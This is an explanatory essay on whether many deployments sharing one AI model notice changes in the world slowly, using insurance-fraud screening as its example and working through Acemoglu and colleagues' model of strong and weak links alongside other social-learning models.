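# Do shared AI models adapt more slowly to change, and do weakly linked, diverse deployments help?

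## The question and the ideas it rests on

Algorithmic monoculture is when many deployments rely on one AI model, or on models that share data, weights or design closely enough to behave alike. A deployment is one installation of a model in use, with its own users, instructions and memory, and sometimes its own additional training. The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where planting a single crop raises the risk that one disease destroys the whole harvest. Much of the writing on algorithmic monoculture concerns fairness and accuracy, such as whether every employer rejects the same job applicants. Separate work in economics concerns how groups adapt to change. In *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2023) argue that a group whose members all take the best current action will be slow to learn that the best action has changed.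 They argue that a group does much better if it contains small communities that act differently and pass on what they find through slow, occasional contact. Their theory is about people and may or may not carry over to AI systems, which often share training data and blind spots.

### Forty insurers and a new kind of fraud

Suppose forty motor insurers screen claims with the same model. The model gives each claim a score, a human investigator looks at the high scorers, and the insurer pays the rest. The model learned to detect fraud from years of staged collisions. Then fraudsters start inflating the repair bills for genuine accidents and supporting them with AI-generated photographs. The model gives these claims ordinary scores at all forty companies.

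The change in fraud methods is real. Aviva (2026), a British insurer, reports that fraudsters in its UK motor business are moving from staged collisions to exaggerated claims for damage, repairs, credit hire and injury, and that more claims now include AI-generated images. It is also realistic for one supplier to have forty customers. Shift Technology (2025), which sells fraud-detection software, says it has more than 100, though they may not all run the same model. Insurers' use of generative AI is at an earlier stage. EIOPA (2026), the European Union's insurance supervisor, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds were using it, mostly in trial projects.

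A single insurer would see very little wrong. It finds out whether a claim is fraudulent if it investigates, but if it simply pays the claim, it records the cost and never learns that the photographs were false. Average repair costs creep up, but rising prices for parts and labour offer an innocent explanation. (According to Aviva, fraudsters often use wider cost pressures as their justification.) The model still catches the staged collisions that remain, so the share of flagged claims that turn out to be fraudulent may not fall.

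The insurer could ask the other thirty-nine companies whether their systems have flagged anything new. If each company ran its own model, and each model had an independent one-in-ten chance of picking up the new pattern, the chance that at least one of the forty would do so is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 98.5%. If all forty use the same model, the chance stays at one in ten, however many companies the insurer asks. Statisticians describe this with an effective number of learners, which is the number of fully independent learners that would carry as much information as a given number of correlated ones. For the model's scores, the effective number here is one. The other companies can still offer useful information from outside the model, such as an investigator's hunch or the result of a spot check.

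### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Worries about a case like this one usually combine three claims: that shared models fail together, that groups relying on them are slow to notice a change, and that diverse, weakly linked deployments cure this slowness.

Common failure has the most developed literature. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised it in 2021. As *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises their result, welfare can fall when many decision makers adopt the same algorithm, even if it beats every alternative each of them has, because their errors correlate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the limiting case, in which institutions that use the same model make perfectly correlated errors. The world in these models does not change while the algorithms decide, so the models cannot show whether anyone would miss a change.

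An example shows how common failure can hold while the other two claims are false. Suppose each of the forty insurers handles 1,000 claims a week, of which 2% are the new fraud, and sends one claim in 200 to an investigator, chosen at random regardless of its score. An insurer on its own then makes five spot checks a week and can expect to find a case of the new fraud about once in ten weeks. If all forty send their results to the vendor, the vendor gets 200 spot checks a week, including about four cases of the new fraud. Provided the investigators recognise the fraud, a pattern emerges within weeks, and one update repairs the model for every insurer. Until then all forty have paid fraudulent claims, but as a group they have noticed the problem quickly.

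Replacing the shared model with forty different ones would make things worse if all were trained on the same years of staged collisions and the companies compared notes only occasionally. All forty models would still miss the fraud. Some insurer would find a case in the first week, but a single odd claim doesn't establish a pattern, and that insurer would wait about ten more weeks for its second.

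The Insurance Council of Australia's *ICA, EXL and Shift launch new collaboration to build insurance fraud detection* (2025) announces a pooled arrangement, a national platform through which insurers can share fraud patterns and coordinate investigations. This combines common software with fast communication, but a launch announcement is not evidence that the platform catches new fraud sooner. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* provides better evidence that models can be alike without being slow to adapt. It simulates a freight market where language models act for the shippers. The models' choices were extremely similar on the first day, and how long they stayed similar depended on the market's institutions rather than on the models.

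### Exploration, and who pays for it

A shift is a change in the world after which the action or prediction that used to be best no longer is. Adaptivity is how quickly and how fully a group moves to the better action after a shift, measured by the group's long-run average payoff. To adapt, somebody has to find out that another action is now better. This normally requires exploration, which is trying an action that does not look best now in order to learn about it. Exploitation is doing what looks best on present knowledge, such as paying a low-scoring claim. Sending that claim to an investigator anyway would be exploration, which takes up the investigator's morning and usually frustrates an honest customer.

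The standard mathematical setting for this trade-off is the bandit problem, named after the slot machine. A player chooses among several arms with unknown average payouts and sees only the payout of the arm just pulled. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) uses a version with two arms and a long line of players, each of whom picks the arm with the better average so far. Players either see all earlier results or belong to separate groups and see only their own group's results. Over 1,000 pulls, the population identified the better arm more often when it had more separate groups, and Hedden and Raghavan prove that separate groups do better in general if the line of players is long enough. If the better arm happens to pay poorly at the start and everyone sees the same results, everyone may abandon it for good. Separate groups see different early results, so they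 are less likely to all abandon it.

The result is less directly relevant to late noticing than it seems, because the arms never change. It concerns finding a good option in the first place. Hedden and Raghavan also call the pooled condition monoculture, but they vary who sees whose results, not who runs which model. Forty insurers could all run the same model without sharing results, or each run a different model and pool their results every night.

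The bandit result is consistent with the arithmetic above, where pooling helped, because the exploration comes from a different source in each case. Greedy players explore only because they do not yet know better, and pooling removes that ignorance too soon. The insurers' spot checks continue by rule, regardless of past results, so pooling only adds up their findings. Hedden and Raghavan make a related point against their own objection. They note that Google, Netflix and other large platforms experiment deliberately, and that even a little randomness or variety among users can supply enough exploration without deliberate experiments. Much of the argument about late noticing therefore depends on whether anyone keeps exploring once the shared model appears to work.

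### Strong and weak links

Network topology is the pattern of who can learn from whom. A strong link lets two learners see each other's actions and payoffs immediately, as when two insurers share a data platform. A weak link passes information only occasionally, as when two insurers' fraud managers meet at a yearly conference.

The distinction goes back to the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who argued in *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973) that close friends tend to know the same people, so the only tie between two social circles is almost always a weak one. News therefore reaches more people through weak ties than through close friends, who mostly repeat it to each other.

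Granovetter defined the strength of a tie as a mixture of time, emotional intensity, intimacy and mutual services, most of which mean nothing between two software installations. Acemoglu and colleagues keep only the speed of contact and, for strong links, a pull towards doing what one's neighbours do. In their account, slow contact has its own benefit. People in constant contact soon settle on the same action, and then nobody is trying the alternative when the world changes. Without any contact, some isolated community will discover the change, but the others won't learn of it. A weak link lets the discovery spread without making the community conform. A closely connected group adapts slowly because its members communicate too well, not because they share a model, so forty insurers with forty unrelated models could also notice a change late.

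### Independent errors, and what deployments share

Two models make independent errors if learning that one got an input wrong does not change the probability that the other did. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, independence implies that they are both right or both wrong on a share p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) of inputs. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would both be wrong on 1% of inputs. Errors are correlated when two models are wrong on the same inputs more often than independence implies.

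Two models can also fail together more often than expected because some inputs are harder than others, a problem examined in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026). Suppose that half of all claims are easy and both models get every one right, while on the other half each is right 80% of the time. Each model still scores 90% overall, but both are wrong on 2% of claims, twice the 1% expected if their errors were independent, even though nothing links their errors except the difficulty of the claims. Jo and colleagues prove that a rich enough account of such hidden factors can make any pattern of joint errors look independent. Whether errors count as independent therefore depends on which factors the analyst chooses to account for. The insurers lose the money in either case, but the remedy depends on the cause. A different model might catch the forged photographs if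 they got through because of a flaw in the shared weights, but probably not if they got through because they are very good forgeries.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) uses "component sharing hypothesis" to mean the idea that a common base model or common training data leads separate systems to exclude the same people. Deployments can share other components too, and customers have more control over some components than others.

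| What deployments share | What that means for two insurers | Can the customer change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Their models learned from the same texts, images or old claims | No, except by choosing a model with a different history |
| Pretrained weights | The same numbers, fixed in the main training run, drive both systems | Only by moving to another base model |
| Fine-tuning | Both use the vendor's one round of further training on fraud cases | Yes, if the provider or licence allows it and the insurer has the data and skills |
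| Instructions | Both use the same prompt, rules and score threshold | Yes, cheaply |
| Memory | Both systems look up the same documents and past cases | Yes |
| Provider | One company hosts, updates and retrains both systems | Yes, by changing supplier, which is slow and may leave the training data much the same |

In practice, customers mostly use the cheaper methods in the table. EIOPA found that insurers rely heavily on third-party providers, either buying off-the-shelf products or building on pretrained models. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 38% of respondents let the model look up their own documents, which leaves the weights unchanged, 21% fine-tune, and 27% do neither. A document store does little to help discover a new fraud, but it spreads the knowledge well once someone has found the fraud and written it down.

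The forty insurers file the inflated claims they paid as honest ones. If the provider trains next year's model on those files, the model learns to treat such claims as honest. This is a retraining loop, in which an AI system's outputs shape the beliefs or texts on which it is later trained.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Real cases are useful because their stakes, users and delays are real. But each happened only once, with no second industry using diverse models for comparison, and the records tend to include only what somebody noticed. For example, the value of motor fraud detected by Aviva rose 39%, but it is unknown how much of that rise came from more fraud and how much from better detection.

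Measurements of how often models err on the same questions bear directly on common failure. But they are taken at one point in time, on fixed sets of questions, so they can't show how fast anyone would react to a change. The results also depend on which models are compared. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models hardly seemed correlated, and the correlation appeared only after other developers' models were added.

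Experiments can introduce a change and vary who learns from whom, so they are the best direct test of whether shared models notice change late and whether weakly linked, diverse deployments help. Human participants arrive with different histories and make different mistakes, so even if weak links help people, they may not help copies of one model. Experiments with language models avoid that problem, but their tasks are usually small and artificial, and a result for one generation of models may not hold for the next. Simulations can run for far longer and with far larger groups, but their agents follow whatever learning rules the programmer chose.

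A proof that weak links help can come only from a mathematical model, and it holds for learners that meet the model's stated assumptions. For AI systems, the doubtful assumption is that separate communities will end up doing different things if left to themselves.

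## A model of learning with strong and weak links

Acemoglu and colleagues' 2023 model, revised in 2024, describes a group of agents, who could be people or firms, repeatedly choosing between the same two actions. One action has a payoff exactly one unit higher than the other. Occasionally the better action changes, and the agents aren't told. How quickly they find out depends on who is linked to whom.

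An insurer deciding how to handle repair bills fits this description. It can pay based on photographs (Action 0) or send an assessor to look at the car (Action 1). Action 0 is cheaper while forged photographs are rare, but Action 1 becomes cheaper once they are common.

### Shocks, links and mistakes

The environment changes through payoff shocks, which arrive at random times at an average rate of λ (lambda) per unit of time. After each shock, either action is equally likely to be the better one until the next shock. On average, half of the shocks therefore leave the better action unchanged, and the other half are shifts. All agents have the same preferences and start on Action 0.

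Strong links always carry information, while a weak link can be dormant, active or inactive. A dormant link carries no information but can be activated. A single clock for the whole network ticks at rate γ (gamma), and each tick activates one dormant weak link, chosen at random from those connecting agents who are playing different actions. The two agents then see each other's actions and payoffs. After that, the link becomes inactive and can't be activated until another clock, with rate φ (phi), makes it dormant again.

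Agents also make mistakes, at rate ε (epsilon) for the group as a whole. Each time, a randomly chosen agent takes the action it did not intend. For example, a clerk at the insurer might send out an assessor by accident, and the assessor might find that the damage in the photographs does not exist. The agent sees the other action's payoff, so a mistake works as accidental exploration. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that mistakes are much rarer than shocks or weak-link contacts.

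An agent receives the payoff of its action plus a bonus of τ (tau) for each strongly linked neighbour taking the same action. In the basic model, agents consider only their current payoff, so they never explore on purpose.

The paper measures adaptivity by what it calls average welfare, the long-run average share of agents playing the better action just before each shock. This excludes the bonus τ. A score of 1 would mean that everyone had always found the better action before the next shock, and agents choosing at random would score ½. To calculate the score, Acemoglu and colleagues record who is playing what, which action is better and which weak links are dormant, only at the moments when shocks occur. Mistakes can eventually take the network from any such state to any other, so each state has a definite long-run frequency. Their Theorem 2 shows that the score is the average share of agents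 who are right across these states, weighted by the frequencies.

The coin toss at each shock helps explain many of the later results. If a share f of the group is taking the better action just before a shock, the share just after it is either f or 1 − f, each with probability ½. The average share just after a shock is therefore ½ for every network, however its agents are linked. A network's score is ½ plus the average share of agents who move from the worse action to the better one before the next shock.

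### Why a strongly linked group plays one action

An agent that has just learned which action is better becomes less sure of it over time, because a shock may have occurred since. The probability of no shock in a time t is e^(−λt), and after a shock the two actions are equally likely to be better. Without new information, the agent's confidence in its action is therefore ½ + ½e^(−λt). With λ = 1, this falls to about 0.525 after three units of time. Because it never falls below ½, the agent has no reason to switch until it gets new information, and it keeps the old action even when it knows almost nothing about which one is better.

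An agent can get new information in three ways: a weak link activates, a strongly linked neighbour plays something different, or the agent itself makes a mistake. When two strongly linked agents play different actions, each sees both payoffs, so both know which action is better. The agent on the worse action would gain one unit by switching but lose the bonuses from neighbours who share its current action. At least one of its d neighbours is already on the better action, so it can lose at most (d − 1)τ. If τ is at most 1/d_max, where d_max is the largest number of strong links any agent has, the loss is smaller than the gain and the agent switches. Its other neighbours then face the same comparison, and so on along the chain.

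This is the argument for Theorem 1, which states that agents joined by any path of strong links always play the same action if τ ≤ 1/d_max. Even with no wish to conform (τ = 0), these agents still end up playing the same action because they have the same information and the same goal.

If the wish to conform is so strong that τ exceeds 1/d_min, where d_min is the smallest number of strong links that any agent has, nobody ever leaves Action 0. Even an agent that knows Action 1 is better would lose more in bonuses than it gained by switching. Between the two thresholds, a strongly linked network can split. Acemoglu and colleagues give an example with τ = 2/5 in which half the network plays Action 1 and the other half plays Action 0, because each agent has more neighbours in its own half.

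### The ceiling without weak links

Consider a single strongly linked group with no weak links. After a shock, it is on the better action with probability ½, in which case it stays there until the next shock. If it is on the worse action, it switches only if an agent makes a mistake before the next shock. That agent sees the better payoff, and the whole group follows it. Mistakes and shocks occur independently at rates ε and λ, so the probability that a mistake comes first is ε/(λ + ε).

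The group's score is therefore ½ plus half of ε/(λ + ε). Theorem 3 makes this the ceiling for every network without weak links:

average welfare ≤ ½ + ε/(2(λ + ε)).

The score falls below this ceiling when a network consists of several strongly linked parts with no contact between them, because a mistake then helps only the part where it happens.

With λ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the chance that a mistake comes before the next shock is 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. Half of that is about 0.005, so the ceiling is 0.505. A group whose members immediately share everything they learn is right 50.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Adding members does not raise this ceiling, because the formula does not include group size.

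However, strong links are a poor way to organise a group only when the world changes faster than mistakes can reveal the change. The ceiling rises to 0.75 if mistakes are as frequent as shocks, and to about 0.955 if λ is 0.001 and ε stays at 0.01, so that about ten mistakes occur for every shock.

### From two agents to many islands

Weak links do not help automatically. Acemoglu and colleagues compare two agents joined by a strong link with two joined by a weak one, and the weakly linked pair scores lower. If both agents are playing the worse action and one switches to the better action by mistake, a strong link leads the other to switch immediately. With a weak link, the other switches only when the link activates. Both agents then play the same action, so both are wrong after the next shift, just as a strongly linked pair would be.

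The weakly linked pair scores ½ + (1 − m)q/2 and the strongly linked pair scores ½ + q/2, where q is ε/(λ + ε) and m is the share of shocks that occur while the weakly linked pair disagrees. In the worked example both scores lie between 0.500 and 0.505, so the loss is very small. The pair has no third member who is still doing something different after the two have compared results.

A network of islands is made up of groups with strong links inside them and only weak links between them. By Theorem 1, each island acts as one agent, but different islands can play different actions. Proposition 1 gives an upper limit on how well such a network can do. The limit depends on how much of the time the islands disagree and how many people play the better action during that time.

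Disagreement ends when weak links have brought every island round to the better action. Let p be the probability that this happens between one shock and the next, given that the islands disagreed at the start. Once they all agree, the weak links are useless and only a mistake can produce disagreement again. The long-run share of shocks that find the islands in disagreement is

1/(1 + 2p + 2pλ/ε).

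The ratio λ/ε is large when mistakes are rare, so even a small p greatly lowers the network's score. With λ = 1, ε = 0.01 and p = 0.1, the islands disagree only about 5% of the time. The score then cannot exceed about 0.53, even if nearly everyone is right whenever the islands disagree. With p = 0.001, they disagree 83% of the time, and the limit is about 0.92.

But disagreement alone does not raise the score. If half the agents play each action and no information moves, the score is ½. On average there are γ/λ weak-link contacts between one shock and the next, and each corrects one island. Proposition 1 uses the best case, in which the contacts reach the largest islands first. Suppose 1,000 agents live on ten islands of 100, with two contacts between shocks. Those contacts can correct at most 200 agents, so the score during disagreement cannot exceed 0.7. If instead one island has 910 agents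 and the other nine have ten each, a single contact can correct 910 agents.

Raising γ gives more contacts, but it also brings the islands into agreement sooner, which raises p. A network of equal islands cannot avoid this trade-off, because correcting most of its members takes many contacts, and with that many contacts no members still differ. In an example from the 2024 revision, many equal clusters do better when joined by weak links than by strong ones, but only slightly better than coin-tossing. Each contact corrects only one of the k clusters, so the gain is about γ/(λk), which shrinks as k grows.

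### One shift in a star of ten

The conflict is weaker when the islands differ greatly in size. In what Acemoglu and colleagues call a star network, most agents belong to one strongly linked core. Each remaining agent is a leaf, connected only by one weak link to the core. One contact with a leaf that holds the correct belief corrects the whole core, but influence in the other direction changes only one leaf's belief per contact.

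In this example, a network has a core of six agents and four leaves, A, B, C and D. Action 0 is better at first, and the core plays it. Leaves A and B still play Action 1, which they learned about during an earlier period when it was better. The core has since switched back to Action 0, but no weak link has yet passed this information to A or B. All four weak links are dormant.

| What happens | Core | A, B, C, D | Agents on the better action |
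|---|---|---|---|
| Action 0 is better | 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 8 of 10 |
| A shock makes Action 1 better | 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 of 10 |
| The link to A activates | 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 8 of 10 |
| The link to C activates | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 9 of 10 |
| A shock makes Action 0 better | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 of 10 |
| The link to D activates | 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 7 of 10 |

No agent changes its behaviour when the first shift comes, so the eight agents on Action 0 are now wrong and A and B are right by accident. The next tick of the γ clock can select only the link to A or the link to B, because C and D are playing the same action as the core. It selects the link to A. One member of the core sees that A is earning more and switches to A's action, and the other five switch with it.

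The core now disagrees with C and D, so the same timed process begins to correct them. C learns that Action 1 is better and switches to it. D does not learn this before the second shift, so it is the only agent still playing Action 0 when that shift makes Action 0 better again. D's link then activates, and the core switches back to Action 0.

If φ is small enough, the links to A and C are inactive by this point, so the core cannot correct those two leaves. They keep playing Action 1, which is now the worse action. The leaves come to hold different actions because each keeps playing the one it last learned was best, and they learned this at different times. At the start, when everyone is on Action 0, the first difference has to come from a mistake.

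If the clock had ticked once more before the second shock, D would have switched too. All ten agents would then have been using the better action, giving the highest possible score, and the weak links would have had no other action to pass on. The second shock would have made all ten wrong. With ε = 0.01, they would then have waited an average of 100 units of time for a mistake, and about 100 more shocks would have arrived during that wait.

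This small star cannot do well at any speed of contact. If γ equals λ, the core has only a 50% chance of getting information from A or B before the next shock. If γ is ten times λ, that chance rises to about 91%. But three contacts are enough to bring all ten agents into agreement, and the same change raises the chance of three contacts before the next shock from 12.5% to about 75%.

### Why large stars do better

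Adding many more leaves solves this problem. There can then be enough contacts between one shock and the next for information about nearly every shift to reach the core, but few enough relative to the number of leaves that most leaves stay uncorrected.

Theorem 4 has two parts. The first is a ranking: for any network there is a star with the same number of agents that does at least as well. Acemoglu and colleagues prove it for very rare mistakes, and for weak links that either recover immediately after use (φ tends to infinity) or practically never recover (φ tends to zero). The argument for links that recover immediately runs as follows:

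- Each weak-link contact corrects exactly one island, whatever the arrangement. Networks with the same number of islands therefore have the same long-run chance of having any given number of islands on the better action.
- Since the arrangement does not affect how many islands are right, it is best to move as many agents as possible onto the island that is right most often, and to leave one agent on each of the others.
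- If that large island is wrong while somebody else is right, it should hear as soon as possible. In a star every weak link leads to the core, so the first contact always reaches it. In other arrangements the first contact may only pass the news from one small island to another.

The first part of Theorem 4 ranks the star ahead of other networks as ε goes to zero, but every network's score tends to ½ in that limit, so none does much better than chance. This happens because the islands in any network of fixed size eventually all agree, and the wait for a mistake that would separate them grows without limit as ε shrinks.

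The second part of the theorem is that a star's score approaches 1 as the number of agents n and the number of islands m both grow without limit while m/n goes to zero, provided that φ is much smaller than λ and λ is much smaller than γ. The islands are the core and the leaves, so there are m − 1 leaves. The condition on m/n keeps the leaves from lowering the average. On average only about half of them are on the better action, so if the core were always right and a tenth of all agents were leaves, the score would be about 0.95.

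The appendix meets these conditions by letting γ grow in proportion to λ√m and φ shrink in proportion to λ divided by the fourth root of m. If γ and φ exactly equal these expressions, a star with 10,000 leaves has about 100 weak-link contacts between shocks, and a used link stays inactive for about the time it takes ten shocks to arrive. The core then has about a 99% chance of at least one contact before the next shock, provided some leaf still has something to report.

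The proof does not establish this proviso. It shows that a contact almost certainly takes place between shocks, and concludes that the core almost always plays the better action. That conclusion also requires some leaf with a dormant link to be on the better action already at each shift. This assumption is reasonable when there are many leaves. Suppose 10,000 leaves are evenly split between the two actions. At 100 contacts per shock, they would all end up on the same action only after about fifty more periods had favoured that action than the other. This could still happen by chance, and the star, like any other network, would then have to wait for a mistake. The theorem doesn't specify how many leaves are enough for a given rate of mistakes.

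The inactive state helps keep the leaves' actions diverse. When everyone agrees on the worse action, a mistake can switch one leaf to the better one. If that leaf's link recovered immediately after each use, the model could pick it repeatedly, since it picks only links between agents who differ. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that the network could then quickly return to full agreement. A pause after each use protects the leaf from correction for a while, but it also stops the leaf from passing anything on, so the pause cannot be too long. If weak links never recovered, they would eventually all become inactive, leaving only the strong ones.

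### How patient the agents can be

So far agents have cared only about their current payoff. An agent that also cares about later payoffs might try the other action on purpose, and then the group would not have to wait for a mistake. Theorem 5 gives a condition under which nobody does so. Agents now choose at random moments, once per unit of time on average, and value the payoff at their next choice at β times the current one, the payoff after that at β² times, and so on. They behave exactly as in the basic model if

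β < τd_min/(2 + τd_max).

The condition comes from comparing what an agent loses by exploring with the most it could gain. An agent with no idea which action is better expects the same material payoff from either. If it tries the action its neighbours are not playing, it gives up its bonuses for matching them, which are worth at least τd_min. In return it learns which action is better and can use that knowledge later. If the bonuses are worth more than the best possible later gain, the agent does not explore.

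Acemoglu and colleagues note that a larger τ raises the limit on β, and suggest that τ can be large enough to bring the limit close to 1. But when τ is above 1/d_min, no agent ever leaves the initial action and the score is exactly ½. For any smaller τ, the limit on β is at most one third. So where agents can adapt at all, the theorem covers only those who give the payoff at their next choice less than a third of the weight they give the present one.

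The limit on β is even stricter for the star. A leaf that consists of one agent has no strong links, so d_min and the limit on β are both zero. That agent has nobody to match, so it gives up no bonus by exploring. Replacing each leaf with a pair of strongly linked agents raises the limit only slightly. If the core has 20 members who are all linked to one another, d_max is 19, τ can be at most 1/19, and the limit on β is 1/57, or about 0.018.

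Patience could still help a star, because a patient leaf that explored would give the core more to learn from. This weakens the case against strong links, because the ceiling of 0.505 holds for groups in which nobody explores deliberately. A strongly linked group with a few patient members could rise well above it.

### The assumptions behind the result

Agents can never detect a shift from their own payoffs. The model fixes only the payoff gap between the two actions, so a fall in earnings need not mean that the other action has become better. The insurer whose repair costs rise gradually with the price of parts is in this position. If agents could recognise a shift from their own results, everyone would switch at once and the score would be 1 in any network, even one with no links. Many real cases fall between these extremes, as does the model in *Learning from Neighbours about a Changing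 State* (Dasaratha, Golub and Hak, 2023), where agents receive private signals about the state.

By contrast, an agent in contact with anyone taking a different action compares the two payoffs once and knows for certain which action is better. This is why one leaf can switch the whole core, and why the number of leaves that agree with each other makes no difference. An insurer, however, could not tell from one forged photograph reported by a competitor whether sending assessors to every garage is worth the cost. If the core needed several reports before changing its action, a single remaining leaf like D could not have switched it.

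Mistakes have to be rare for the group as a whole, not just for each agent. Since ε is the rate for the whole group, each member of a larger group makes fewer mistakes at the same ε. In a group of 1,000 with ε = 0.01, each agent makes a mistake on average once in 100,000 units of time. If each agent instead made mistakes at a rate of 0.01, the group would make ten per unit of time, and with λ = 1 the formula for a strongly linked group would give about 0.955 instead of 0.505. Deliberate tests, such as the insurers' spot checks, would have the same effect. One agent assigned to try the other action ten times per unit of time would raise the whole group to about 0.955 without any weak links.

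The leaves differ from the core because they are out of touch, not because they choose to explore or have any special talent or taste for the other action. A leaf that learned the truth would switch immediately, as any other agent would. All the agents start out identical, and differences in when they make mistakes or receive news are enough to make them diverge. It is less clear whether AI systems built on the same data would diverge in this way.

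Being out of date is useful here partly because the model has only two actions. When the better action changes, the group already knows the new one, and a leaf that missed the last change may still be using it. An insurer that never stopped sending assessors would be such a leaf. It would overspend for years while photographs were reliable, then be the first to find that they no longer matched the cars. If a new type of fraud called for a check that no insurer had ever tried, even the most out-of-date leaf would not be using it.

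## Other mathematical models of learning about a changing world

The agents in Acemoglu and colleagues' model learn only by comparing payoffs. Most organisations also get some evidence of their own. An insurer, for example, sees odd photographs and hears complaints from garages, though neither proves anything. Other economists and engineers have modelled groups whose members receive such noisy evidence. These groups can recover from a shift without separate communities or anyone making a mistake. They still need members whose information differs, but the kind of difference varies from model to model.

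### How long a herd can last

In the simplest case, which Moscarini, Ottaviani and Smith (1998) studied in *Social learning in a changing world*, people choose one after another between two actions. Each person sees all the earlier choices but not their outcomes, and gets one private signal about which action is better now. If the earlier choices favour one action strongly enough, the next person will choose it whatever their own signal. The following person learns nothing new from that choice, so they do the same. Economists call this an informational cascade. In a world that never changes, it lasts for ever, even if it began with a few misleading signals.

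In a changing world, everyone knows that the evidence behind the cascade is getting older. Let s be the probability that the better action switches between one decision and the next. During a cascade, the gap between the shared belief and ½ shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2s at each decision. Eventually a private signal can tip someone's choice again, and the herd breaks. If signals are right with probability a, the longest possible cascade is

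log(1 − 2a(1 − a)) / log(1 − 2s).

With signals that are right 80% of the time, this comes to about 19 decisions if the chance of a switch is 1%, and about 190 if it is 0.1%. Weaker signals also prolong the herd, because the shared belief has to fall further before they can outweigh it.

If the world changes fast enough, no herd forms at all. A cascade on one action can start only if s is below a(1 − a), which is 16% in this example. Since a(1 − a) never exceeds ¼, switching probabilities between ¼ and ¾ rule out cascades for any quality of signal. (Above ¾, the world flips so regularly that old information becomes useful again.)

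The private signal plays the role that a mistake plays in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, where an agent that has become unsure has nothing else to act on. The end of a cascade does not guarantee a correct choice, since the next few signals may be wrong and restart the old herd. The result also requires everyone to know how often the world changes, because people who wrongly believed that the world never changed would never discount the old choices.

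### Why seeing more can leave a group worse off

Signals are free in Moscarini and colleagues' model but have a price in Lévy, Pęski and Vieille's *Stationary social learning in a changing environment* (2022). In each period, a very large population of new agents arrives. Each agent looks at a random sample of past actions, chooses whether to buy a signal, and then acts. A correct action earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

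Suppose a signal is right 80% of the time and costs 0.05. An agent who sees nobody else's action buys it and earns 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 on average. Lévy and colleagues prove that agents who see one or two past actions also earn exactly 0.75 on average, even if the world rarely changes. Some of them save the price of the signal by copying, but they are wrong often enough to cancel the saving.

To see why, suppose that agents who see two matching actions always copy them, and only those who see one of each buy a signal. If a share x of the population plays Action 1, the share in the next period is

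x² + 2x(1 − x)f,

where f is 0.8 if Action 1 is now better and 0.2 if it is worse. When x is small, it therefore grows by a factor of about 1.6 in each period when Action 1 is better and shrinks to about 0.4 of its size in each period when it is worse. Starting from one agent in 100, ten bad periods reduce the share to about one in a million. Ten good periods then bring it back only to about one in 8,500. Agreement builds faster than it breaks down, so the population ends up stuck on one action for good, whatever happens in the world.

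Actions in such a population would carry no information, so nobody would have reason to copy them, which contradicts the supposition. In equilibrium, even agents who see two matching actions must be willing to buy a signal. The match therefore cannot make them more than 75% confident, because above that level the signal would not be worth its price.

This limit explains how observing a second action can lower the average payoff. When signals vary in strength, agents who see one action do better than agents who see none. If signals are costly and the world changes slowly enough, seeing one action makes every agent as confident as the limit allows. When agents see two actions, they cannot exceed the limit if the two match, and they are left at 50% confidence if the two differ, so the average payoff is lower. In a fixed world, observing two actions is enough for the whole population to end up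 right.

Larger samples do not reliably solve the problem. When the state rarely changes, most agents play the same action most of the time. After a shift, they keep playing the old action until enough agents deviate, and then they switch quickly. In a 2024 revision, Lévy and colleagues show that if signals are accurate and cheap enough, and shifts rare enough, there is an equilibrium in which agents earn no more than if they observed nobody, whatever their sample size. Accurate signals can hurt because they lead everyone to the same action, so few agents are playing a different one when the state next shifts. In numerical results for samples of three, more accurate signals lowered welfare over part of the range. In the 2022 version, Lévy and colleagues also report that agents can gain from seeing older actions, since these resemble each other less. The out-of-date leaves in a star network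 help for a similar reason.

The model offers little evidence about weak links, because everyone samples from the same population and there are no separate communities. The loss comes from agents' incentives, not from a limit on what the group could learn. When shifts are rare, a planner who set the rules could make the group almost always right with very few agents buying signals. Under one such rule, agents rarely buy when their sample is unanimous and buy more often the more evenly it is split. Forty insurers that agreed on a minimum rate of spot checks would be applying the same idea. Lévy and colleagues also find that if signals are free and occasionally close to conclusive, the loss disappears as shifts become rare.

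### Why sources should differ in quality

In the models so far, agents see only which of two actions others chose, so a slight change of mind stays hidden. Dasaratha and colleagues let agents report a number instead, such as an insurer's estimate of how far garages inflate their bills. The true number, θ (theta), drifts over time:

θ_t = ρθ_(t−1) + ν_t,

where ρ (rho) sets how much of the old value persists and ν_t is a random change with variance 1. In each period every agent gets a private signal about the current θ and sees its neighbours' estimates from earlier periods. It then reports its own best estimate.

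The best estimate is a weighted sum of the agent's signal and its neighbours' past estimates, and in equilibrium the weights stay the same over time. They depend on how accurate each estimate is and on how its errors go together with those of the others. For two unbiased estimates with error variances v₁ and v₂ and covariance c, the weight on the second is

(v₁ − c) / (v₁ + v₂ − 2c).

If the errors are unrelated, c is zero and the more accurate estimate gets more weight. If c is larger than v₁, the second estimate gets a negative weight, so the agent moves away from it. Dasaratha and colleagues call this anti-imitation.

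They explain its use with an example of a perfectly informed source, several media outlets and a reader. The outlets learn the true number from the source one period late and also have their own noisy signals about its current value. The reader sees only what the outlets reported last period. Suppose there are forty outlets, ρ is 1, and the true number rose from 10 two periods ago to 12 last period. The reader cannot know about any later change, so the best the reader can do is recover the 12.

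If every outlet's signal has an error variance of 1, each outlet gives equal weight to its signal and the old announcement. Their reports average about 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 10 = 11. Adding outlets cancels out the noise in their signals but leaves the average at 11, because every outlet gives the old value of 10 the same weight. The reader cannot tell whether the value rose from 10 to 12 or stayed at 11.

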